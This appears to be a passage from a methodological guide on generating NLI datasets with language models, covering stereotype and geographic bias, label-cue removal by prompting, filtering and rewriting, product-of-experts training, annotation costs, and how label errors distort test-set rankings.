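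The lists for "women" and "men" are similar. GPT-4 added dresses, yoga and shopping for women, and suits, football and the gym for men. Proebsting and Poliak conclude that the models' stereotypes resemble the crowd's, with women linked to appearance, the home and leisure, and men to work, sport and violence. Some of the words are not stereotypes, since beards and shaving are more common among men. The paper ranks the words without giving their PMI values, so readers can't tell whether a model's stereotypes are stronger or weaker than the crowd's.

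They also measured, for each label, which words in the premise went with which words in the hypothesis. This matters more for NLI because a stereotype can become linked to a label. When a caption mentioned women, GPT-4's contradictions were significantly more likely to mention suits and men. When it mentioned men, they were more likely to mention women. Changing the subject's gender is an easy way to write a contradiction, and crowd workers did it too. The suits are more worrying, because a classifier trained on these pairs could learn to treat a woman in a suit as a sign of contradiction. Nobody has tested this. A few associations went against the stereotype, such as Llama and Mistral adding "scientist" to entailments about a woman, but these were not statistically significant.

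The words most associated with most racial and ethnic terms were uninformative ones such as "is" and "the". This is probably because the models mentioned race much less often than SNLI's crowd did, which left too few examples to analyse, so the result doesn't show that the models have no racial stereotypes. The words associated with age mostly reflected the task. Entailments about old people used synonyms such as "senior", and contradictions used opposites such as "young".

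### Western places

Generated text can also over-represent some parts of the world. Earlier research had found too many Western names and places in model-written biographies, so Liu and colleagues checked WANLI for the same problem. They used software to find place names in the text and match each one to a country. They did not do this with people's names, because guessing a person's origin from a name is unreliable and raises ethical problems.

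| | MultiNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Place names in Europe or North America | 71% | 79% |
| Place names in the United States | 26% | 46% |
| Countries mentioned | 227 | 210 |

GPT-3 wrote WANLI's pairs by imitating examples from MultiNLI, but the share of American places is 20 percentage points higher in WANLI. The examples left out MultiNLI's telephone conversations, which are American, so their removal should have lowered the share. The increase therefore most likely comes from GPT-3 itself. WANLI still mentions almost as many countries as MultiNLI, though most of them must appear rarely.

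This imbalance doesn't make any label wrong, but it gives a classifier fewer training examples about the rest of the world. In one example from *SEA-NLI*, the premise is that Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis is that he bought a bedding item. The correct label is contradiction, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian, a large tropical fruit. A classifier without this knowledge could easily answer "entailment".

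## Removing word cues by prompting, filtering and rewriting

SNLI's instructions don't tell writers to avoid particular words, and GPT-4 wrote a contradiction about swimming for about a third of the captions. A dataset builder can forbid such habits in the prompt, discard the pairs that show them, or write new premises under which the same words fit a different label. *SEA-NLI*, a dataset on Southeast Asian cultures, combined strict prompt rules with very heavy filtering.

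### Rules in the prompt

The dataset's builders started from 7,904 Wikipedia topics, such as foods, landmarks and musical instruments, covering eight countries. For each topic, GPT-5.2 wrote a premise and three hypotheses in English and in a regional language. In a pilot of 2,400 pairs, many words were tied to one label. Neutral hypotheses, for example, were full of hedges such as "might" and "perhaps". The builders then added rules to the prompt banning the words they had found.

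| Rule | Cue it targets |
|---|---|
| The three hypotheses for a premise differ in length by at most four words | Length |
| An entailment may not reuse many of the premise's words | Word overlap |
| An entailment may not just swap a general noun for a specific one, or the reverse ("animal" and "dog") | Generic nouns |
| A contradiction may not just add "not" or "no" | Negation |
| A neutral hypothesis may not contain hedges or words of intensity | "Might", "possibly" |
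| Neutral hypotheses and contradictions may not contain absolute words | "All", "none", "always", "only" |

One item from the finished dataset illustrates the rules. In the premise, a customer at a Thai food stall orders iced tea with less sugar, and the vendor fills a plastic cup with ice and hands it over. The entailed hypothesis is that the vendor handed over a very cold drink. The neutral hypothesis is that the vendor took payment and added a straw and a tissue, ordinary actions that the premise doesn't mention. In the contradiction, the vendor serves hot tea in a ceramic cup, with a spoon "instead of ice". No hypothesis contains "not" or "might", but "instead of" could become a cue for contradiction if GPT-5.2 used it often.

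GPT-5.2 followed the rules only partly. On the pairs it wrote with the revised prompt, guessing labels from hypothesis length still scored 51%, and guessing from word overlap scored 57%. Some of the rules may also create new cues. If the prompt bans "always" from neutral hypotheses and contradictions but allows it in entailments, any hypothesis containing "always" is probably an entailment. It is safer to ban a word under all three labels, or to require it equally often under each.

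The builders did not test the rules one at a time, so we can't tell which ones helped. Keinan and Tsarfaty tested each of their rules separately. Each contradiction in their Hebrew dataset comes from a rule that edits an entailment, so they could train a classifier for each rule to tell its contradictions from entailments using the hypotheses alone. Guessing would score 50%. They then dropped six rules.

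| Rule | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Negate the verb | 98% | Dropped |
| Change "can" or "must" to its opposite | 96% | Dropped |
| Negate existence ("there is", "there is no") | 95% | Dropped |
| Reverse the order of events | 94% | Dropped |
| Swap a time expression | 82% | Dropped |
| Change how certain the statement is | Not given | Dropped |
| Swap an adjective for its opposite | 71% | Kept |
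| Swap one person for another | 52% | Kept |

Swapping adjectives still leaks the label a good deal, but it produced only 5% of the contradictions. Someone building a dataset with a language model can run the same test by asking for one kind of contradiction in each call, recording the kind, and testing each kind separately.

Dropping a leaky rule also removes a real part of the language. People do contradict each other by saying "not", and without such pairs in its training data, a classifier has no examples of this to learn from. If negation matters for the intended use, it is better to keep it and include it under every label. For example, "The vendor did not serve the tea hot" is an entailment for the iced tea premise.

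### Keeping only the pairs that classifiers get wrong

*SEA-NLI* then used two classifiers as filters. One was a logistic regression on word counts, trained on the English versions of the dataset's own pairs. The other was DeBERTa-v3, an English neural network already trained for NLI. A pair survived only if both classifiers got it wrong. GPT-5.2 rewrote the rest under stricter instructions, and *SEA-NLI* filtered them again. Researchers call this adversarial filtering, because the data are chosen to defeat a model.

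Of the 23,712 pairs, only 492 (2.07%) survived the first round. Three more rounds added 1.23%, 1.28% and 0.82% before the builders stopped. The filter removes easy but valid inferences along with pairs whose wording gives away the label. The builders reasoned that DeBERTa has little knowledge of Southeast Asia, so any pair it labels correctly must contain a shortcut. But anyone who knows that hot tea isn't iced tea can label the contradiction above correctly, without knowing anything about Thailand or relying on word cues.

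The dataset has a normal set of 1,443 pairs, which the paper describes as the survivors of the first round, and a hard set of 717 rewritten pairs. The paper doesn't explain how 492 survivors became 1,443 pairs. A likely explanation is that the builders kept all three hypotheses for a premise if any one survived, since the normal set has three hypotheses per premise and 1,443 is 3 × 481. If so, about two thirds of the normal set did not pass the filter, and comparing the two sets is close to comparing unfiltered with filtered data.

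In the regional languages, seventeen models had an average weighted F1 of 81.9% on the normal set and 70.3% on the hard set, compared with 84.1% and 70.9% in English. The builders attribute most of the difficulty to missing cultural knowledge, and some of their evidence supports this. Giving a model a summary of the topic raised its score on both sets, and models adapted to the region generally scored higher than the versions they were adapted from.

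### What else the filter lets through

A filter that keeps only the pairs whose labels a classifier disagrees with will also keep most mislabelled pairs, because a good classifier disagrees with a wrong label. Suppose 100 of 10,000 generated pairs are mislabelled, and a classifier recognizes the true relation in 98% of all pairs. It gets about 198 of the 9,900 correctly labelled pairs wrong, and it disagrees with the label on about 98 of the 100 mislabelled pairs. Both groups survive, so filtering raises the error rate from 1% to about 33%. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the share of surviving pairs that are mislabelled.

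The main protection against this was human review. Twenty-seven native speakers from the eight countries, who had passed a qualifying test on NLI, read the whole final dataset. They changed 8.89% of the labels, or about 190, and flagged 1.48% of the items for problems such as bad grammar or ambiguity, compared with 4.12% in an unfiltered sample. Without this step, the hard set would have marked correct answers wrong. The paper gives no separate figures for the normal and hard sets, or for unfiltered pairs, so it is unclear how much the filter concentrated the errors. If most of the changed labels were among the roughly 1,200 pairs that survived filtering, the error rate there was nearer 16%.

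The review also had fewer annotators in some languages. The final label was a majority vote, but the Filipino items had one annotator, and the Khmer, Malay and Tamil items had two each, which left no majority when they disagreed. These four groups make up 47% of the dataset. The annotators' task was to check whether the label was correct, which suggests that they saw the proposed label and may have accepted doubtful ones.

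The builders report high agreement among the annotators, 0.96 on the final dataset. Their statistic, an intraclass correlation for the average of a group, rises with the size of the group. Eight annotators with an individual reliability of 0.75 would reach 0.96 together, so the figure isn't comparable to a Cohen's kappa. The change between rounds is more informative. Agreement was lower on the final dataset than on an unfiltered sample in all six countries where both figures are available, falling from 1.00 to 0.82 in Myanmar and from 1.00 to 0.90 in Malaysia. These drops are consistent with the idea that this kind of filter keeps disputed pairs as well as difficult ones.

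A filtered dataset is also hardest for models that resemble the filter. The table groups the scores in *SEA-NLI* by model type and language.

| Models | Language | Normal set | Hard set | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small classifiers trained on NLI data | English | 70.3 | 47.2 | 23.1 |
| The same three | Regional | 70.7 | 55.5 | 15.3 |
| Fourteen generative models | English | 87.0 | 76.0 | 11.0 |
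| The same fourteen | Regional | 84.3 | 73.5 | 10.8 |

The small classifiers, which are close relatives of DeBERTa, lost 23 points in English, the language the filters worked in, but 15 points on the same items in the regional languages. The generative models lost about 11 points in both. About 8 points of the small classifiers' loss in English therefore seem to come from the choice of filter rather than the questions themselves. The rest is probably due to real difficulty and any wrong labels the reviewers missed. Filtering again with an unrelated model and comparing the results would have measured the effect of the filter choice directly.

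Shortcuts also remain, so the builders' statement that they found no patterns a model could use as a shortcut is too strong. In their own bias analysis, guessing from word overlap scored 54.1% on the normal set, barely below the 57.0% before filtering, and 39.7% on the hard set. Guessing from length fell to 39.0% on the normal set but scored 54.0% on the hard set, more than before filtering. The builders attribute the hard-set score to that set having more entailments than other labels, which may be right, but a model can exploit an uneven label mix too.

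The filter Liu and colleagues built for WANLI avoids part of the problem. It ranks pairs by how much a classifier's predictions vary during training, without using the intended label. Predictions for a clear pair with a wrong label stay steady, so the pair ranks low and the filter drops it. Ambiguous pairs still rank high, and people have to read them.

### Rewriting the premise

A dataset builder can keep a hypothesis that gives away its label by writing a second premise that makes another label correct. Srikanth and Rudinger did this by hand. For example, "The boys are outside" follows from a premise about two boys on an outdoor trampoline but contradicts one that puts the trampoline inside. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* automates the rewriting.

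The method first ranks two-word phrases in SNLI by how strongly they give away a label. For a phrase *w* and a label *l*, the score is

log(count(w, l)) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

where p(l) is the label's share of the whole dataset. "Nobody is" appears in 1,784 contradictions and under no other label, so its score is about 7.5 × 1.1, or 8.2. "In the" appears in 33,127 contradictions, but only 42% of its uses are contradictions, so it scores about 2.4. Taking the logarithm of the count matters. With the raw count, "in the" comes first on the list.

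GPT-5-mini then edited the premises of pairs containing the top phrases, changing as few words as possible. Entailments became contradictions, contradictions became entailments, and half of the neutral pairs became entailments and half became contradictions. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every new pair, and the method kept only those that both accepted. This added 14,631 new training pairs to the 14,631 originals.

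The share of "nobody is" hypotheses labelled contradiction fell from 1.00 to 0.50, which removes most of the cue. Each hypothesis received only one new premise, so "nobody is" now appears in contradiction and entailment pairs but never in neutral ones. Writing a premise for each hypothesis's two missing labels would bring the share down to a third.

A small classifier trained on SNLI labeled both examples correctly in 63.5% of 468 pairs of original and rewritten examples from the validation data, and in 81.0% after more training on the new data. Training on the originals and rewrites alone lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. When half of each round's training data were freshly drawn ordinary SNLI examples, accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell only to 88.4%, and the gain on the pairs was the same. Builders who add corrective data to an existing set should mix it in the same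 way.

The gain is less certain than it looks, because the same model wrote the training and validation rewrites under the same instructions, and the paper reports no test on data from any other source. The judges also followed the unusual rule that any person or object not mentioned in the premise does not exist. Under SNLI's usual reading, a hypothesis that mentions an extra person is often neutral, but these judges would accept it as a contradiction. The paper mentions a manual check of the validation pairs but gives no agreement figure.

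The method also depends on a list of phrases, so a classifier can still use phrases that fall below the cut-off or patterns that no word list captures, such as sentence length.

### Statistical filtering

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, filtered pairs by the cues they contain instead of by whether a classifier fails on them. Their statistic compares a feature's link to a label with what chance would produce:

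z = (p(l | x) − 1/3) / √( (1/3 × 2/3) / n )

Here *x* is the feature and *n* is the number of pairs that have it. In GPT-4's version of SNLI, "swimming" appears in 16,281 hypotheses, 92% of them contradictions, which gives a z of about 159. A word that appears ten times, eight of them under one label, has a z of 3.1. Cues that are both strong and common therefore get the highest z, and filtering them does the most good. The features were words, two-word phrases, hypothesis length, word overlap with the premise, and the prediction of a hypothesis-only classifier.

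The filter builds the dataset in batches. Before each batch, it recalculates z on the pairs accepted so far and lists the most biased features for each label. It then rejects any new pair that has a feature on its label's list. If "nobody" is listed only for contradiction, a hypothesis containing it can still enter as an entailment, which helps balance the word across labels.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on SNLI and used it to generate pairs. The filter removed about 85% of them because the model had learned the crowd workers' habits along with the task. The researchers then trained the model again to make the rejected patterns less likely. Dataset builders who use a commercial model can't do that, so they have to change the prompt and generate more pairs than they need.

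Before applying the z filter, Wu and colleagues kept a pair only if a strong NLI model gave its label a high probability, which is the opposite of how *SEA-NLI* used a classifier. They found that the removed pairs mostly had bad grammar or wrong labels. Their method therefore avoids collecting mislabelled pairs, but it favours pairs that existing models already handle and carries over those models' mistakes.

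The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, on SNLI's whole test set and on its hard part, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Training data and method | Whole SNLI test set | Hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 90.5 | 80.3 |
| Original SNLI plus filtered generated pairs | 90.7 | 81.8 |
| SNLI and generated pairs, both filtered | 88.1 | 82.8 |
| Original SNLI, product of experts | 90.3 | 82.9 |
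| Both filtered, product of experts | 87.7 | 84.5 |

Filtering raised the score on the hard part of the test set by about 2.5 points and lowered the score on the whole set by 2.4. Some of that drop is expected, since part of the original score came from the cues. On HANS, the word-overlap test, filtering MultiNLI in the same way raised BERT's score from 54.4% to 67.7%. Stronger classifiers gained less, with an average gain across five tests of 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base and 1.2 for RoBERTa-large.

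### Discounting cues during training

Product of experts, the method in the last two rows of the table, changes how a classifier is trained rather than the data. The first step is to train a hypothesis-only classifier. While the main classifier trains, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the products to sum to one. The main classifier learns from the error in this combined prediction, and only the main classifier is used after training.

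Suppose a contradiction begins with "Nobody", and the hypothesis-only classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The main classifier, still untrained, gives contradiction 0.34 and the others 0.33 each. Multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives contradiction a combined probability of 0.306 / 0.339, or 0.90. The training loss, minus the logarithm of that probability, is 0.10, compared with 1.08 for the main classifier alone. Because the loss is already small, this pair changes the main classifier little, and the classifier learns mainly from pairs whose wording doesn't reveal the label.

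In the results from Wu and colleagues, product of experts on the original SNLI did as well as generating and filtering hundreds of thousands of pairs on the hard part of the test set, and it lost almost nothing on the whole test set. It is the cheaper method to try first for someone who only wants a better classifier from an existing leaky dataset. Combining it with the filtered data gave the best score on the hard part. The two rows come from single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

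*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026), a newer and weaker study, uses a simpler variant that gives less weight to training pairs on which the hypothesis-only classifier is confident. Accuracy on SNLI was 89.1%, against 89.3% for ordinary training, and the share of predictions that matched the hypothesis-only classifier's fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. This result is hard to interpret because Mathew reports that classifier's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. A perfect classifier would match the hypothesis-only classifier exactly as often as the latter is right, so 45% is about what a perfect classifier would show if the lower figure is correct.

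Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, tried to remove the bias completely. Their model estimates how probable the premise is given the hypothesis and each possible label, then picks the label that makes the premise most probable. If the model treats the labels as equally likely beforehand, the hypothesis alone can't favour any of them. This worked as intended, and the model was no less accurate on SNLI's hard part than on the whole test set. But predicting a whole premise is much harder than choosing among three labels, and the model was less accurate than an ordinary classifier built on the same base model, at 70.8% against 90.8% overall and 73.2% against 81.0% on the hard part.

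Training methods like these help only the people who use them, because the cues stay in the dataset. The methods don't remove cues from a test set, and any model later trained on the data in the ordinary way will learn them.

### An order of work

Most of these methods are compatible, and the order matters because each step can undo an earlier one.

1. Generate a pilot. About 2,100 premises with three hypotheses each are enough to repeat the hypothesis-only test at the size Keinan and Tsarfaty used.
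2. Run the hypothesis-only test on the pilot, with a trained classifier. Also try guessing from length and from word overlap.
3. List the give-away words and phrases, using z or the logarithmic score above so that common cues come first. Read some of the hypotheses that contain them, because the list shows the words but not the habit behind them.
4. Change the prompt and generate a new pilot from different premises. Rules should apply to all three labels. If GPT-5.2's record is a guide, they will reduce the cues without removing them, so it makes sense to stop when a new version no longer lowers the scores.
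5. Generate the full dataset and filter it. Statistical filtering suits training data. If a test set needs adversarial filtering, choose a filter model unlike the models to be tested, and keep a random unfiltered part so that readers can compare the scores.
6. Have people relabel the data after filtering, without seeing the intended labels. A sample is enough for pairs that passed a statistical filter. Every pair that survived an adversarial filter needs reading, preferably by three people, because that is where the wrong labels collect.
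7. Run the tests again on the final data, since filtering and relabelling both change the mix of labels and words.

A low hypothesis-only score after these changes does not prove that they worked. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compares several ways of collecting hypotheses from people and warns that the lower scores of the new methods may only mean that the data are worse. Even pairs with random labels would score 33%, the same as guessing. The final test should therefore also train a classifier on both sentences and score it on an NLI dataset that someone else built. If that score falls along with the hypothesis-only score, the changes have probably damaged the labels as well as removing the cues.

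## What generation and checking cost

Generating NLI pairs with a language model costs so little that it hardly affects a project's budget. Checking the pairs costs about as much as before because people still have to read them. The total cost depends mainly on how many pairs people read and how many hours the researchers spend on prompts.

### What people were paid

Bowman and colleagues describe how they collected SNLI but give no pay rate. For MultiNLI, Williams and colleagues mention only a bonus for checkers. They labelled 1% of the pairs themselves and paid $1 each time a checker's label matched theirs.

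In 2020, *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* set pay for both writing and labelling with FairWork, a tool that adjusts pay to reach $15 an hour based on how long workers say a task takes. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) had workers write three hypotheses for each text, following MultiNLI's procedure. *What does the Failure to Reason with "Respectively" in Zero/Few-Shot Settings* (2023) paid for labels only, and *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked annotators to explain their labels.

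| Study | Task | Pay per task | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* | Write one hypothesis | $0.30 (Wikipedia) or $0.40 (news) | $15 target |
| *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* | Label one pair | $0.15 (Wikipedia) or $0.175 (news) | $15 target |
| *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* | Write three hypotheses | $1.00, rising to $1.20 by the fifth round, plus bonuses | Not given |
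| Liu and colleagues (WANLI) | Label one pair, revising it if needed | $0.12 | $22.72 median |
| *What does the Failure to Reason with "Respectively" in Zero/Few-Shot Settings* | Label one pair | $0.12 | $16–27 |
| *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* | Label one pair and explain the label | $0.60 | $12–18 |

At the 2020 rates, writing 570,152 hypotheses for a dataset of SNLI's size would cost $171,000 to $228,000. Buying four more labels for each of 56,951 pairs, as Bowman and colleagues did, would add $34,000 to $40,000. SNLI itself probably cost less, because its premises are photo captions, which are quicker to read than news or encyclopedia sentences.

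The rate per task is only part of the cost. Collecting about 3,000 pairs from news text for *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* cost $1,791, or about 60 cents a pair. The 20 cents above the writing rate presumably covered platform fees and relabelling the test pairs.

Unreliable workers can more than double the cost of crowdsourced data. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Its crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but discarding the unreliable ones raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Students recruited locally cost $68.75 per 100.

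### What models charge for the same writing

Using a model to write SNLI's hypotheses would take about 190,000 calls, one per premise, each returning three hypotheses. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. This estimate assumes 400 input tokens per call for SNLI's instructions, a sample answer and a 14-word caption, and 60 output tokens for three hypotheses of about eight words each and their formatting. The whole job would then take 76 million input tokens and 11.4 million output tokens.

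Many recent models also generate reasoning before they answer, and providers bill it as output, so the last column adds 500 tokens of reasoning per call. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) gives the prices for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives those for GPT-5.2 Pro and for an open model run on the builder's own hardware.

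| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, self-hosted | $0.05–0.25 for either | $4–22 | $9–46 |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 / $10 | $209 | $1,159 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3 / $15 | $399 | $1,824 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21 / $168 | $3,511 | $19,471 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since, so anyone planning a dataset should recalculate the cost at current prices. The figure for the open model covers computing but not setup time. Even the most expensive cell is about a ninth of the lowest estimate for human writing. A dataset builder who can wait a day may pay less. Panahi and colleagues used OpenAI's batch service, which returns results within 24 hours at half price.

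Actual bills are also small. Liu and colleagues paid $677.89 in November 2021 for the 372,404 pairs GPT-3 wrote for WANLI, or about 0.18 cents each. Panahi and colleagues generated more than 100,000 Farsi hypotheses in about six hours on one A100 data-centre graphics processor, which would cost about $12 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Their labelling requests to GPT-4o-mini averaged about 250 tokens, at $0.15 per million tokens. They don't give a total, but labelling all 116,688 pairs at that rate would cost about $4.40.

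The choice of model can affect cost more than the number of calls. *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (2025) reports a cost of $326 for two benchmarks that test how well models judge summaries. About 14,000 calls to o1, a reasoning model used to insert errors into good summaries, cost $222, while 1.3 million calls to GPT-4o mini, used to estimate ratings, cost $98.

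### Paying for rejected pairs

Only 492 of the 23,712 pairs in *SEA-NLI* passed the first round of filtering, so GPT-5.2 wrote about 48 pairs for each one kept. At the GPT-5 price with reasoning, a pair costs about 0.2 cents, so 48 cost about 10 cents. In the later rounds, GPT-5.2 rewrote roughly 80 to 120 pairs for each one that passed, which would cost 16 to 25 cents. Even with such a strict filter, each surviving pair costs about as much as one or two human labels.

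Running the filters before human review saves money. For WANLI, two workers reviewed each of 118,724 pairs at 12 cents per review, for a total of $28,494, or 42 times what GPT-3 cost. Reviewing all 287,241 pairs left after the obvious failures were removed would have cost about $69,000.

A cheaper generator can also cost more overall if more of its drafts need correcting. *InstructLR* (2025) estimates the cost of producing 50,000 instruction-response pairs in a low-resource language. Gemini 2.5 Pro would write them for $45, and a professional would review them for $20,000, or 40 cents each. GPT-4o would write them for $37.50, but 70% of its drafts needed correcting in early tests, compared with 15% of Gemini's. Saving $7.50 on generation would leave the reviewer with more than four times as many drafts to fix. The $45 excludes prompt tokens, but even ten times that amount would be small next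 to the cost of review.

### Checking and the researchers' own hours

*SEA-NLI* paid its annotators $17 an hour but doesn't give a total cost. If three people judged each of the 2,160 final pairs and took a minute each time, the work would take 108 hours and cost about $1,840. A minute is a reasonable guess because people needed 36 to 72 seconds per example in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, though WANLI's pay rates imply only about 19 seconds per pair.

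The actual number of annotators ranged from one for Filipino to eight for Thai. If they all read every pair in their own language, the final dataset would have taken 7,880 judgements and cost about $2,230. The annotators had also read 120 pilot pairs and 300 unfiltered pairs per country. On the same assumptions, these would have taken 10,860 judgements and cost about $3,080, more than the final dataset.

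Longer texts cost more to check. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading-comprehension datasets. Collecting 1,242 answers to the generated questions from screened Prolific workers cost $1,744, or $1.40 each. Three people answered each question, so the answers cost about $4.20 per question. The team paid another $256 to 16 researchers who compared generated items with human-written ones.

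Neither sum includes the time Gill and colleagues spent on prompts. One of them read 421 questions and 926 edited texts while testing and revising the prompts, which would take about 45 hours at an assumed two minutes each. Some of this work can't be reused across datasets, since asking for one question of each reasoning type improved the results for one dataset but made them much worse for the other. Small checks also overestimated validity. A prompt that produced 16 valid questions out of 16 later produced 88.7% valid questions in a sample of 100.

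*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* criticizes papers that treat the provider's fee as the whole cost of annotation. Its example is Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2026), who cite their $104 in fees as evidence that even modestly funded studies can afford large-scale annotation.

### A budget for a modest dataset

The table estimates the cost of 30,000 training pairs and a test set of 3,000 pairs that have passed a filter as strict as SEA-NLI's first round. It assumes GPT-5 with reasoning, three pairs per call, one minute per judgement at $17 an hour, and $40 an hour for the researcher. The training check uses 384 pairs per label, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if roughly 90% of the labels are correct.

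| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the training pairs | 10,000 calls | $61 |
| Model writes candidates for the test set | 48,300 calls | $295 |
| Two people read three pilots of 300 pairs | 1,800 judgements | $510 |
| Two people check a sample of the training pairs | 2,304 judgements | $653 |
| Three people label every test pair | 9,000 judgements | $2,550 |
| Researcher writes and revises prompts | 80 hours | $3,200 |
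| Total | | $7,269 |

The model accounts for about 5% of the total cost. Labelling the test set costs almost nine times as much as generating it, even though the filter discards 98% of the model's output. Without the filter, generating the test set would cost $6.

Checking the training set costs much less per pair than checking the test set. The cost of checking hardly grows with the size of the training set, because the number of pairs to sample depends on the precision wanted. A training set of 300,000 pairs would raise the generation cost to $610 and leave the checking cost at $653. If the builder had to discard as many crowd answers as *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* did, labelling the test set would cost about $5,800 instead of $2,550. Platform fees would be extra.

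### What a cheap label leaves out

Having a model do the labelling too could cut this budget. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli made an early case for this in *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (2023), and the price gap in newer studies is wide. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), having people label 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech cost $416, or 8.3 cents each. Having GPT-5.2 label 25,974 comments cost $28, or about 0.1 cents each. Neither figure includes the cost of writing the guidelines, which also served as the model's prompt.

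The cost gap between models and crowd workers can nearly close when each request is long and the model is expensive. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* assumes about 10,000 tokens per example. At that length, an example costs at most a quarter of a cent on a self-hosted model but about 36 cents on GPT-5.2 Pro. Crowd workers cost £0.41 for an example labelled three times, including fees.

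Claims about savings also depend on the human price used for comparison. *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes a system that gives most pairs to models and the hardest to people, and tests it on V-SNLI, a version of SNLI with pictures. The paper's lowest human price is 1.5 cents per pair, about a tenth of what the NLI studies above paid for a label. It also assumes that a person takes 10 seconds per pair, about half the time WANLI's workers took. A first pass by a language model cost 38 cents and reached 78.73% accuracy. The system needed people to help raise accuracy to its target of 88.45%.

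One way to account for errors is to divide the price by the accuracy, which gives the cost per correct label. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, 100 correct labels cost $59.82 from crowd workers and $85.13 from the more accurate students. These figures don't count the discarded workers. The measure favours cheap labellers even when they are often wrong, and it assumes that someone can tell which labels are correct.

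Panahi and colleagues' data show that finding the wrong labels could cost far more than the labelling itself. At their prices, GPT-4o-mini would label 50,000 pairs for about $1.90. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 72.6% of a sample, so people would probably dispute about 13,700 of the 50,000. Dividing the price by this agreement rate raises it to only $2.60. But nobody knows which labels are in dispute, and having a person read every pair once would cost $7,500 at 15 cents per pair.

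A lower price per pair can also buy less useful data. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* compared two ways of spending $1,791 on news text. The money bought either 2,734 training pairs with hypotheses written by workers or 6,627 pairs that software matched from existing sentences and workers only labelled. A RoBERTa classifier averaged 56.6% across nine test sets when trained on the written pairs and 52.8% when trained on the matched pairs. On Wikipedia text, the two methods were almost even, at 53.6% and 53.8%. The software was much cruder than a current language model, so the result is weak evidence about generated hypotheses, but it shows why price per pair is a poor way to compare methods.

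It may not be worth paying people to correct the model's labels in training data. When Gekhman and colleagues filtered out doubtful labels in TrueTeacher, the classifier did not improve. The $7,500 would be better spent on a test set, where it would buy three human labels for each of about 16,700 pairs.

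## Using generated data as a test set

Classifiers can learn a lot from data that contains wrong labels. Training on WANLI and GNLI improved classifiers on unfamiliar text, although careful readers dispute many of the labels in these datasets. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced human-written training data with model-written data on eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets. Performance fell only slightly until 90% of the data came from a model, then dropped severely when they replaced the last 10%.

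A test set cannot tolerate label errors the way training data can, because models are scored against its labels. It also has to be hard enough to distinguish good models from better ones, and fair to all of them.

### What wrong labels do to scores and rankings

If 10% of a test set's labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. Any other model's score is

score = (1 − e)·a + e·r

where *e* is the share of wrong labels, *a* is the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled pairs, and *r* is the share of wrongly labelled pairs on which the model gives the same wrong label as the dataset.

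Suppose 10% of a test set's labels are wrong. Model A is right on 96% of all pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the dataset's. It errs on 4% of the wrongly labelled pairs, and since there are two wrong labels to choose from, half of those errors match the dataset by chance. Its score is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 86.6%. Model B is right on 92% of the correctly labelled pairs but repeats half of the dataset's wrong labels. Its score is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 87.8%, which ranks it above A. But even if B gets the other half of the wrongly labelled pairs right, its true accuracy is 87.8%, more than 8 points below A's.

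B overtakes A only if it repeats more than 78% of the wrong labels when 5% of labels are wrong, 38% when 10% are wrong, or 18% when 20% are wrong. That much repetition is plausible when the tested model and whoever set the labels share a habit, such as treating a likely detail as if it were stated in the premise.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, work out the harmless case, in which two models are equally accurate on the wrongly labelled items. The errors then shrink the gap between the models without reversing it. To judge whether the order is reliable, they calculate

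z = (a − b)·√N / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))

where *a* and *b* are now the two observed scores and *N* is the number of items. A *z* of 1.96 is the usual threshold for 95% confidence. The share of wrong labels cancels out of the formula, so they conclude that some noise does not affect the significance of a ranking.

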